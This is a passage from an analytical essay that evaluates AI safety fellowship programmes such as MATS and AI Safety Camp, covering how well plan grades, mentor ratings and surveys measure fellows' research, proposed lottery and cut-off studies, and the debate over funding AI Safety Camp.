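| 9 (winter 2026) | 0.06 (86 fellows) | −0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

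When the three cohorts are pooled, the correlation between plan grades and mentors' ratings is about 0.13. If two fellows are picked at random, the one with the higher plan grade also has the higher mentor's rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

MATS noted that the correlation fell with each cohort, but that may be chance. If the true correlation were the same in all three cohorts, differences this large would occur more than half the time. MATS also concluded that mentors' ratings were the less noisy measure of how well a fellow did. The correlation can't show that, because it would be just as low if the plan grades were accurate and the mentors were guessing.

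Plan grades have almost no relationship with publication. The ninth cohort is weak evidence, since few of its fellows had published by then, but fellows in the seventh had more time to publish and the correlation was still only 0.08. In earlier cohorts, MATS used plan grades to help decide who got the extension, and extension fellows publish more. If it still did so, that alone should have raised the correlation.

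None of the 31 analyses tests whether the fellows whom mentors rate highly go on to publish more. More than half cover only the summer 2026 cohort, for which MATS had no mentor ratings yet. The others use applications to predict mentors' ratings or publications, without comparing the two outcomes. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record helped to predict both, which hints at some overlap. MATS already has the data for a direct comparison. It has publication records for 244 fellows from cohorts 6 to 8, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 if most of them also have ratings.

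### What a mentor's rating means

Mentors rate fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor explains 60–69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. That share would be about 25% if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. The observed share implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

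MATS attributed this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. That may be right, but people who know more about AI safety may also do better research, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct. A second factor explains another 21–23%, so mentors probably make at least one further distinction, but four ratings from one mentor are still closer to one opinion than to four separate ones.

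Mentors also tend to be generous. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS asked them how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing. A score of 5 meant the mentor was undecided, and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped. The average score was 8.1, and MATS reported that 94% of fellows got at least 7.

One reader objected that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result looked more like 6% of fellows failing than 94% succeeding. MATS replied that 46% had received a 9 or 10. A mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving higher scores unless they were obviously justified. A 7 from this mentor might be a stronger endorsement than an 8 from another. MATS had warned that each mentor has their own standards.

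The average for winter 2024 was also 8.1, covering 56 of the 63 fellows. This time MATS also asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation.

The 77% figure implies 43 fellows from one cohort. The 2026 count of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences was 48 for all MATS cohorts combined. This doesn't prove the mentors wrong, because they were describing what fellows could do, and some fellows surely chose to do something else. But a donor who read the 77% as a forecast would have expected far too many papers.

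Judges can also agree about what fellows are good at but disagree about how much it matters. In an online exchange in late 2025, someone from MATS said the bar had risen with every programme for four years, citing mentors' ratings among other evidence. A critic thought it obvious that the median fellow had been getting worse, and wrote that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The person from MATS thought this was false. But both agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about skill at carrying out research, usually machine-learning experiments. The person from MATS thought this was good, while the critic thought the field was losing people who understood which problems mattered.

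The ratings don't settle the argument. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 to 9. Even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret, because the mentors changed along with the fellows.

### Why weak correlations can hide good judgement

MATS's coding test is an example of how selection can hide a relationship. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers cohorts 7 to 9. When an applicant who got in was compared with one who didn't, the one who got in had the higher test score 70–78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS took these correlations as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

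It is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people with low scores never became fellows. In winter 2024, 40% of those whom MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't distinguish between people who all got full marks. The effect of such a narrow range is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among fellows divided by the spread among applicants. Then:

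Correlation among fellows = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation among applicants is 0.5 and fellows' scores vary half as much as applicants' scores, the correlation among fellows is 0.28. A test that helps choose fellows can therefore be of little use for ranking them afterwards.

Selection can even create a negative correlation. A weak coder who gets in probably has some other strength, such as commitment to AI safety. Coding ability and commitment could therefore be unrelated among applicants but negatively correlated among fellows. This would explain why test scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of commitment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

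Unreliable ratings weaken correlations too. The reliability of a measure is the correlation one would get by measuring the same thing twice, for instance with two equally qualified mentors. The expected result is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears as an observed correlation of 0.25. On the same assumption, the pooled correlation of 0.13 between plan grades and mentors' ratings would correspond to a true correlation of 0.26.

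Some fellows were rated by more than one mentor, and the analysis averaged those ratings. Comparing them would show directly how closely mentors agree. For now, the closest thing to a reliability figure comes from applicants, who take a two-part test of research taste. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts. If two parts of the same test agree no better than that, a plan grade and a mentor's rating could hardly agree closely.

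They also measure different things. In winter 2024, graders gave a plan up to 60 of its 100 points for describing a danger from AI and explaining how the research would reduce it. The other 40 were for the planned activities and outputs. A fellow could write an excellent plan and then struggle to run the experiments. In summer 2023, some mentors told fellows to neglect the plan and get on with their research, so a fellow might have received a low grade only because they followed that advice.

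Mentors also want different things. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams that study the internal workings of models favoured applicants with strong mathematics and relevant research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. The median correlation between MATS's central score for applicants and a stream's own ranking was only about 0.20. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for some streams and was negative for others. A low correlation may mean that mentors know what their own projects need.

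MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* is more encouraging. It found that central reviewers' scores for applications explained 18% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of 59 fellows from the ninth cohort. Several scores can fit a small sample partly by luck, and adjusting for this gives the equivalent of a correlation of about 0.35. Reviewers who had seen only an application may therefore have predicted the mentor's view better than people who graded a plan written during the programme, though with so few fellows the difference could be due to chance.

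Adding test scores, education and other details from applications didn't make prediction much more dependable. The full models in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' scores in the three cohorts. If the model for the ninth cohort used nine predictors, as the description suggests, nine columns of random numbers would have explained about 17%. MATS concluded that reviewers can hope to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork".

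### When two committees judge the same paper

Reviewers at machine-learning conferences are a useful benchmark because they judge finished papers and conference organisers have twice tested whether they agree. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, where they had two separate committees review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back at that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat at the 2021 conference, where reviewers weren't told which papers had a second committee.

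| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees' decisions differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

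With a correlation of 0.59, two committees would agree about which of two papers is better roughly 70% of the time. Discussion hardly increased agreement, since the 2021 correlation was already 0.58 before reviewers read the authors' replies and talked to each other. Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the closest calls as agreement, the share of differing decisions fell from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

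The committees had most trouble identifying the best work. In 2021, one recommended 29 papers for the talks and "spotlights" that conferences reserve for their favourites, and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a problem if a few outstanding fellows account for most of a programme's value, as MATS has said it expects. Authors don't seem to be much better judges than reviewers. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time.

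Newer studies also find that reviewers often disagree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated how noisy reviewers were at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. In its simulations, committees of three reviewers disagreed about as often as real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that individual reviewers agreed on 61% of pairwise comparisons of papers. Committees agree more often than individuals because averaging several opinions cancels out some of the noise.

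Both figures are higher than the 54% for plan grades and mentors' ratings, but conference reviewers have an easier task. They read the same paper and fill in the same form, while at MATS, graders read a plan and mentors judge a person. A fairer comparison would use how well reviewers' scores predict something other than another reviewer's score.

Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps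 because clearly written papers are easier to review and to use.

Accepted papers, like fellows, have a narrow range of scores, so some of the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 may come from selection. Citations are also a poor measure of quality. Even so, experienced reviewers reading complete papers predicted later influence about as weakly as MATS's plan grades predicted mentors' opinions. The weak correlations at MATS are therefore not evidence that its graders or mentors are unusually poor judges.

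Agreement between judges wouldn't prove that they judge well, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree with each other and be wrong. This matters more as AI systems take over some of the judging. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS, and MATS used language models to score applications for summer 2026. If the models all undervalue a certain kind of applicant, every applicant of that kind will lose out, whereas inconsistent human reviewers would let some of them through.

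### Judging a programme is easier than judging a fellow

Cortes and Lawrence warned employers against counting papers at top conferences to assess early-career researchers. Someone with two or three submissions can easily be lucky or unlucky with all of them. Luck tends to even out over many papers, so the count is more reliable for a donor judging a whole fellowship.

Their model of the 2014 scores divides the variance of a score on the ten-point scale into 1.28 from what reviewers agree on about the paper, 1.27 from the individual reviewer's opinion of it, and 0.24 from how harsh that reviewer is in general. One reviewer's score is therefore weak evidence about one paper. But if a donor took 40 random papers from each of two fellowships and had a different reviewer score each one, each fellowship's average would have a standard error of about 0.26 points (√(2.79 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.26), so a difference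 of about three-quarters of a point between the averages would probably be real.

Averaging scores can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If the donor recruited them from the fellowships' own mentors, they might all score as generously as the mentors of summer 2023 did, or all like the same popular methods. The donor would do better to include reviewers who have never mentored for either programme, and to hide from all reviewers which fellowship each paper came from.

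## What fellows would have done without the programme

A good paper by a fellow doesn't show that the fellowship caused the research, because the fellow might have written the same paper, or a better one, during a PhD. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for evidence on this from 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. The programmes that mentioned the counterfactual had only asked participants about it.

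### The fellow, the mentor and the project

A fellowship brings together a newcomer, a mentor and a research question, and each might have gone somewhere else without it.

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow would not have joined it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose that 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in AI safety, that 50 of them would have done so anyway, and that half of the other 30 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. The programme has then added 15 researchers to the field.

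There are many candidates for AI safety jobs. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, while Kidd estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. But the number of jobs isn't fixed, since some fellows found organisations that hire people, and others do independent research, which needs a grant rather than a job opening. Programmes also save employers some of the work of finding good candidates, which is useful even if the same number of people end up employed.

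Without the programme, mentors could spend those hours on their own research. At the minimum of an hour a week for 12 weeks, 120 fellows use 1,440 hours of mentors' time, or about three-quarters of one person's working year. The real figure is higher because mentors also read drafts, answer messages and interview applicants. Kidd thinks these are the people the field most lacks. But a mentor with two good fellows may finish more research than they would have alone. What a mentor would do without MATS's support was one of the five main things MATS considered when choosing mentors, according to a report on its summer 2023 programme (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). Alumni can't say much about this because they rarely know what their mentors gave up.

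A fellow's project might have gone ahead with somebody else. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows picked their project from a list or were assigned one, and a mentor could have offered the same project to a PhD student. Another quarter had complete control over their direction, and the rest were somewhere in between. A project that a fellow invented is less likely to happen without that fellow, but another group may still get the same result, as OpenAI did before the Anthropic fellows finished their work on "misaligned personas". Kidd has quoted Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, who thought that something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

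One summer 2023 fellow would have worked remotely with the same mentor, "doing the same thing but in a much worse environment", so MATS improved only that fellow's environment. Another would have spent the summer supporting research on AI capabilities, so MATS changed that fellow's mentor, topic and environment.

### What alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, or 46%.

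| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Working on alignment, in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%) | 78% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% |
| MATS brought the publication forward by more than six months | 10% |
| MATS brought it forward by one to six months | 14% |
| MATS made its quality "much higher" | 8% |

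The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, which 45% had written.

The first two rows show what alumni did, but not what they would have done without the programme. Kidd quotes the third when people ask about the counterfactual. Since only 68% of respondents had published anything, that figure presumably covers only them, which would make it about 38 of the 72 respondents (0.78 × 0.68 × 72 ≈ 38).

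The 78% figure also combines two very different answers, "possibly" and "probably". If all 38 meant "possibly", and that meant one chance in five, then MATS was responsible for about 16% of the publications (0.78 × 0.2). If they all meant "probably", at three chances in four, it was responsible for about 59% (0.78 × 0.75). And a fellow who wouldn't have written one paper without MATS might have written another.

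Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's careers, yet only 24% reported a faster publication, and far more said that theirs might never have existed without the programme. Kidd and the fellows could both be right, because without MATS many fellows might have entered the field later and written about something else. In that case, MATS was necessary for their papers but only accelerated their careers.

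About 85 alumni didn't reply, so the true publication rate could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably much closer to the 68% among those who replied than to either extreme, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

A few respondents thought MATS had done them some harm. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another said MATS had led them into technical research and was less than 70% confident that this was good. A third came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and lost interest for a while. Alumni like the third are presumably among the least likely to answer surveys.

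MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, equivalent to roughly 28% of the 446 fellows it had then had. According to MATS, respondents credited these benefits most often:

| What MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
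| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill was the most frequently mentioned benefit, with 32 mentions, although the table's summary claims that connections and résumés dominated the list. Résumés, connections and references do have 75 mentions combined, but respondents could probably name more than one benefit, so these aren't 75 different people.

The balance between building skills and improving résumés matters because someone else might have filled the job a fellow gets. A more skilled fellow can do research that nobody would otherwise have done, but a better résumé may just move a fellow ahead of another candidate. That helps the field only if employers would otherwise have picked the wrong person.

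MATS treats the 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact, reasoning that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents do look fairly typical in how many had published. Of the 53 from the sixth and seventh cohorts, 39 (74%) had done so, compared with 76% of everyone in those cohorts by the following May. The employment figures are less believable. In them, all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension work at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, although they had only just finished the main programme.

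The bigger worry is whether alumni credit MATS accurately. Those who feel grateful to MATS are more likely to answer its survey and to say that it changed their lives. Even an honest respondent has to guess how their career would have gone without it.

### What the alternatives were

Kidd thinks critics often compare MATS with the wrong alternative. In the argument over Arb's evaluation of AI Safety Camp, Kidd said that the realistic alternative is for junior researchers to apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor replies to their emails, while organisations still struggle to grow, even with extra money. Kidd added that many of the applicants MATS rejects are already very capable and can't find anything better.

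The summer 2023 fellows' answers partly support this. When asked what they might have done that summer instead, 50% said independent research, 46% said studying or building skills by themselves, and 41% said working at a technology company (they could choose more than one). Thirteen would probably have done research under another mentor, and ten of those were students. The two most popular answers fit Kidd's description of people trying to enter the field with little help. The third suggests that some fellows would have spent the summer outside the field, although they could still have moved into AI safety that autumn.

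Seventeen of the 60 fellows also said how usefully they would have spent the summer without MATS. Nine answered "somewhat less usefully" and eight answered "much less usefully". This is weak evidence of a large benefit, because the question was optional and the people asking it had just given the fellows housing, an office and a mentor.

Kidd has also argued that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a job at a safety organisation. This is a good reason to believe that fellows prefer MATS to their alternatives, but they might prefer it only slightly.

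In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant number MATS has published, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may then be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect on them. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because someone might also work unpaid to get a mentor they couldn't get any other way, and the programme could have a large effect on that person. The result does suggest that MATS could have paid some fellows less than the $4,800 a month it offered in summer 2023 without losing them.

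### A lottery among borderline applicants

The cleanest way to measure a fellowship's effect is to choose some fellows by lottery. A programme would first set aside the applicants it definitely wants and those it definitely doesn't, then draw lots among the rest and follow the winners and losers for a few years. Any large difference between them would be due to the fellowship, since nothing else should separate them on average.

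MATS has enough applicants to try this. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The difficulty is that cohorts are small. Suppose that MATS admits 60 people at random and refuses 60, and that half of those it refuses enter the field anyway. By the usual standard, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is then about:

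2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of refused applicants who enter the field and n is the number of people in each group. With p = 0.5 and n = 60, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is 0.26, which means about 75% of the admitted group entering the field, against 50% of the refused group. If the true effect were 10 percentage points, the trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

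The table shows how quickly the numbers grow. The last column uses the $40,800 that Kidd gave as the cost of an extra fellow in 2026, and counts only people who would not otherwise have entered the field:

| True effect | People needed in each group | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 63 | $163,000 |
| 10 points | 390 | $408,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $816,000 |

A donor might pay the first price and refuse the last, but a trial with one cohort could barely distinguish between them. If the two groups of 60 did equally well, though, the 95% interval would run from about −18 to +18 points, which would be strong evidence against a gain of 30 points.

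A trial could do better by measuring when people start work in the field instead of counting how many do. If almost everybody eventually starts, and their starting dates vary with a standard deviation of 12 months, two groups of 60 are enough to detect a gain of about six months (2.8 × 12 × √(2 ÷ 60) ≈ 6.1). If a year of research is worth $80,000, an extra fellow would have to start research about that much sooner to cover the cost of the place. Helping people start sooner is also closer to MATS's stated aim than increasing the number who enter.

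### The argument over a trial at MATS

Commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, a reader who compared the programmes with those in global health suggested that MATS randomise a single round. The reader called surveys of participants one of the lowest forms of evidence, and said that a trial could also show in which ways the programme helps. For instance, fellows might get more jobs but not better ones.

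Kidd doubted that this would be worthwhile, because he expects AI to match people in all areas within a few years. Giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows, even for one cohort, could waste time that the field can't replace. Mentors are also volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept somebody they don't want. The results that matter most, such as new organisations and research that defines a field, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. At three cohorts a year, MATS would choose four or five more cohorts before it had an 18-month result.

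The wait could be even longer, since the reader had already suggested that a study of career progress might need to follow people for three to five years. Other commenters disputed how much a programme would lose by choosing fellows by lottery. One argued that when there are twice as many good applicants as places, the order of the best is mostly noise, so a lottery among them would lose little and might reduce bias. Thomas-Walters cites a set of ratings that gives this some support. A senior researcher rated 60 junior ones and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

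Some people thought it unfair that the best applicant to a flagship programme could lose a place by chance. A supporter of the lottery suggested giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified for the draw. This would be kind and would also improve the experiment, because if both groups could show employers that they had qualified, any remaining difference between them would come more from the training and less from having MATS's name on a résumé.

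Kidd also set out a case for running trials, which was that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could easily fix that if it knew. A panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the programme, so a trial wouldn't have to wait for their careers to develop. The reader pointed out that the proposed trial would test whether the programme helps the people it admits, not whether it chooses them well. Kidd then asked what that knowledge would change, and suggested that it might help donors compare fellowships with academic grants and help MATS's own staff decide what to work on. The reader doubted that it would help donors, because the alternatives haven't had trials either.

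Kidd's objection about mentors is the hardest to answer, but it is much weaker against a small lottery. MATS could let each mentor take their first choices and draw lots only between people the mentor considered about equal. That would protect the best matches, but the trial would be smaller and would need several cohorts to produce a useful answer.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

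Thomas-Walters prefers a method that uses decisions programmes have already made. If a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a line, those just above it should be much like those just below. The method, called a regression discontinuity design, estimates how outcomes change with the score on each side of the line and then measures the jump between them:

Effect at the cut-off = expected outcome just above the line − expected outcome just below it

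Suppose applicants need a score of 70 to get in. If 65% of those who barely made it are working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of those who barely missed, the programme's estimated effect is 15 percentage points. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would give a larger estimate, because people with high scores would have been more likely to work in AI safety anyway.

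The work would be fairly cheap. Programmes already have the scores, and researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without a survey. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way. Most single cohorts are too small, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes. The next cohort could run unchanged, so Kidd's argument from urgency doesn't count against the work.

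A programme could, however, run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. Thomas-Walters recommends announcing in advance which outcomes and methods the analysis will use, and having someone record applicants' careers without knowing who got in. Kidd says that the funder Coefficient Giving has already investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and published none of those investigations.

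MATS would also have trouble finding the right cutoff for comparing fellows with similar applicants who didn't get in. In summer 2026 it used a central score to decide who reached the final stage, but 804 people reached it and only 126 received offers. According to MATS, mentors almost never ranked the people who had only just qualified for that stage. Qualifying therefore barely changed a borderline applicant's chance of becoming a fellow, so comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would show almost no difference even if the fellowship had a large effect on everyone who attended. The useful comparison is within each mentor's list, between the last people to get offers and the first on the waiting list.

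Many people who miss out on MATS will go to another fellowship, so comparing them with MATS fellows would show how much better MATS is than the next option. Somebody choosing between programmes needs to know that, but the comparison would underestimate the value of fellowships for a funder deciding whether the field needs them at all.

Both the lottery and the cut-off design would measure the programme's effect on borderline applicants. Somebody who works with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that ML4Good exists mostly for the best three people in a cohort of 15, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference to borderline applicants. Nobody offered data, but if outstanding people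 gain even a few months each from a good mentor, the critics could be right, and a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the value.

### What happened to scientists who just missed out elsewhere

Economists have made these comparisons for research training in other fields. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied every application for a postdoctoral fellowship from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. It found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. The cut-off design and an ordinary regression gave similar estimates.

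Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that the cut-off design doesn't work for these fellowships. Reviewers score the applications, but NIH staff then decide which to fund, partly based on how well each fits their institute's priorities. From 1996 to 2008, about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores. If staff pass over people who look weak despite a good score, the winners near the cut-off will be better than the losers, and comparing the two groups will overstate the fellowship's effect. One version of the method allows for some exceptions, but Heggeness and colleagues thought there were too many even for that. The same objection would apply to MATS, since its mentors use far more discretion than NIH staff.

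Instead, they matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds, and looked at who later won NIH research grants:

| Later success | Winners | Losers | Raw gap | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any NIH research project grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | 10.1 points | 4.0 to 6.3 points |
| A major independent grant | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8.2 points | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

The raw figures already exclude the applicants with the worst scores, yet matching still removed about half of the gap. Matching can't remove unrecorded differences, so the true effect could be even smaller. The outcome measure also somewhat favours the fellowship, because people who have won one NIH award have learned how to apply for others.

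A trial with 120 people would be too small to detect an effect of about five points. But the effect at MATS could well be bigger. Most biomedical researchers who miss out on the NIH fellowship can carry on in other ways, such as a postdoctoral job paid from a mentor's grant, whereas Kidd says that people who miss out on MATS often have nothing comparable. The NIH's applicants had also finished their doctorates and chosen their field, while many MATS fellows have done neither.

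Russian grants for young scientists in medicine seem to have had no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners with rejected applicants and found no extra increase in the winners' articles, citations or higher doctorates. Adding similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect, but it seemed to come from young scientists who already published a lot before they applied and whose lead kept growing, rather than from the money. A study of MATS would therefore need to compare applicants' earlier publications as well as their scores.

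The Russian result may be weak evidence about mentoring, since those programmes gave researchers grants. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows.

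## Whether results change what is funded and taught

Knowing how good fellows' research is helps a programme avoid the meta trap only if someone acts on it. Funders can stop paying for weak work, and organisers can change which fellows they admit, who mentors them and what they study. AI Safety Camp nearly closed in 2024 after failing to replace lost funding, and people argued publicly about whether it deserved the money.

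### The argument over AI Safety Camp

The camp had received grants funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), the organisers then froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. They had $99,000 left for participants' stipends and nothing for salaries. One of the three staff left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

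In January 2024, Ellen and Linsefors asked for $28,000 to run a minimal version of AI Safety Camp the following year (*This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, 2024). They had offers of $7,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, but would lose these offers if the total fell short.

The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for earlier camps. When Oliver Habryka assessed a later application for the fund, he looked directly at the planned projects and the people leading them. Almost none of them excited him, and he recommended against a grant. He thought the leads were much weaker than in past years, so the record of the earlier camps didn't reassure him.

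This was object-level feedback, but on research plans rather than results. MATS's grades for research plans hardly predicted what its fellows went on to publish, which is a reason for caution. But Habryka was judging a whole camp, and errors in judging individual teams partly cancel out.

Thomas Kwa, one of the MATS fellows behind the theorem on light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, relied more on proxies. Kwa thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had refused for a good reason. Only two of the papers that the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a journal that Kwa considered second-tier and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. This seemed weak output given that the last camp had 52 participants. Kwa expected the best applicants to choose MATS, which had become more prestigious. Kwa also doubted Ellen's ability to recognise good research, because Ellen had promoted arguments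 that advanced AI can never be controlled. Kwa and others considered those arguments unsound.

Lucius Bushnaq, a camp alumnus who had given €5,000, replied that a list of only eight papers could hardly show a decline. Six of the papers came out from 2018 to 2021, or 1.5 a year, and that rate would give about three in 2022 and 2023 combined. If papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 42%, so the two listed for those years are weak evidence of a decline.

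Bushnaq then argued that the number of papers doesn't reflect the camp's worth, and probably doesn't reflect the quality of research organisations much either. Eight papers are too few to show that. Bushnaq's better evidence was two outcomes that a list of the camp's papers would miss. A project begun at the 2022 camp was still going at Apollo Research, and about four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp.

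The organisers also thought papers were the wrong test. Linsefors said most of the value came from what participants learned, and alumni such as Marius Hobbhahn had published plenty since. The camp was meant for people MATS would miss, some of whom got into MATS later. Ellen said the organisers had never aimed at papers, though he would have worried if papers, grants and jobs had all fallen. Not aiming at papers is a reason to take the paper count a little more seriously, since Goodhart's law implies that people are less likely to have distorted a measure they weren't targeting.

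Ellen invited critics to read some of the camp's roughly 50 outputs. In the LessWrong discussion of the appeal, a critic who was apparently Kwa read one, a post about getting AI systems to pursue their goals less forcefully. The critic thought it slightly worse than their own post on a related subject, which had taken nine person-weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish. They estimated that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks, nearly three times as much. A team member put it at 12 to 15, about one and a half times as much, and said much of that was spent learning the subject. Nobody else in the discussion compared a finished project with similar work in this way.

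Hobbhahn agreed that the camp's projects were worse than MATS's, but thought the camp was worth continuing because it was around fifty times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant.

Object-level feedback, which Habryka had used most directly, determined his recommendation but not whether the camp survived. By April 2024, Linsefors had reported that the public appeal had raised just enough to pay the two organisers for one more edition. Some of the money came from alumni, who knew what they had got out of the camp but couldn't easily tell how they would have fared without it.

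### The camp since 2024

The camp has continued to rely on repeated funding appeals. In *We don't want to post again*, Ellen (2025) asked for money to run the eleventh edition. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* records $45,115 in donations, which covered the $40,000 needed to run the camp with two organisers but was far short of the $300,000 that would also have paid for a third organiser and stipends.

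By then, some people who declined to donate were objecting to Ellen's public campaigning against AI as much as to the research. Linsefors replied that Ellen had not accepted any project that Linsefors would have rejected.

AI Safety Camp again struggled to raise money for its next round. Its proposal for a twelfth edition had raised nothing on Manifund by late January 2026, and a separate appeal had raised $20,000 of its $110,000 goal by April. But the camp was recruiting teams again in November.

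AI Safety Camp's organisers changed some things that critics had complained about, though the criticism may not have been the reason. In 2025, a reader suggested letting donors pay for technical research without also funding advocacy. The organisers were reluctant because earmarking created extra work and could cause conflict within the camp. In 2026, the camp offered donors a choice of funding tracks, including one for unrestricted gifts. It also wanted to spend more time getting applicants to examine their core assumptions before starting a project.

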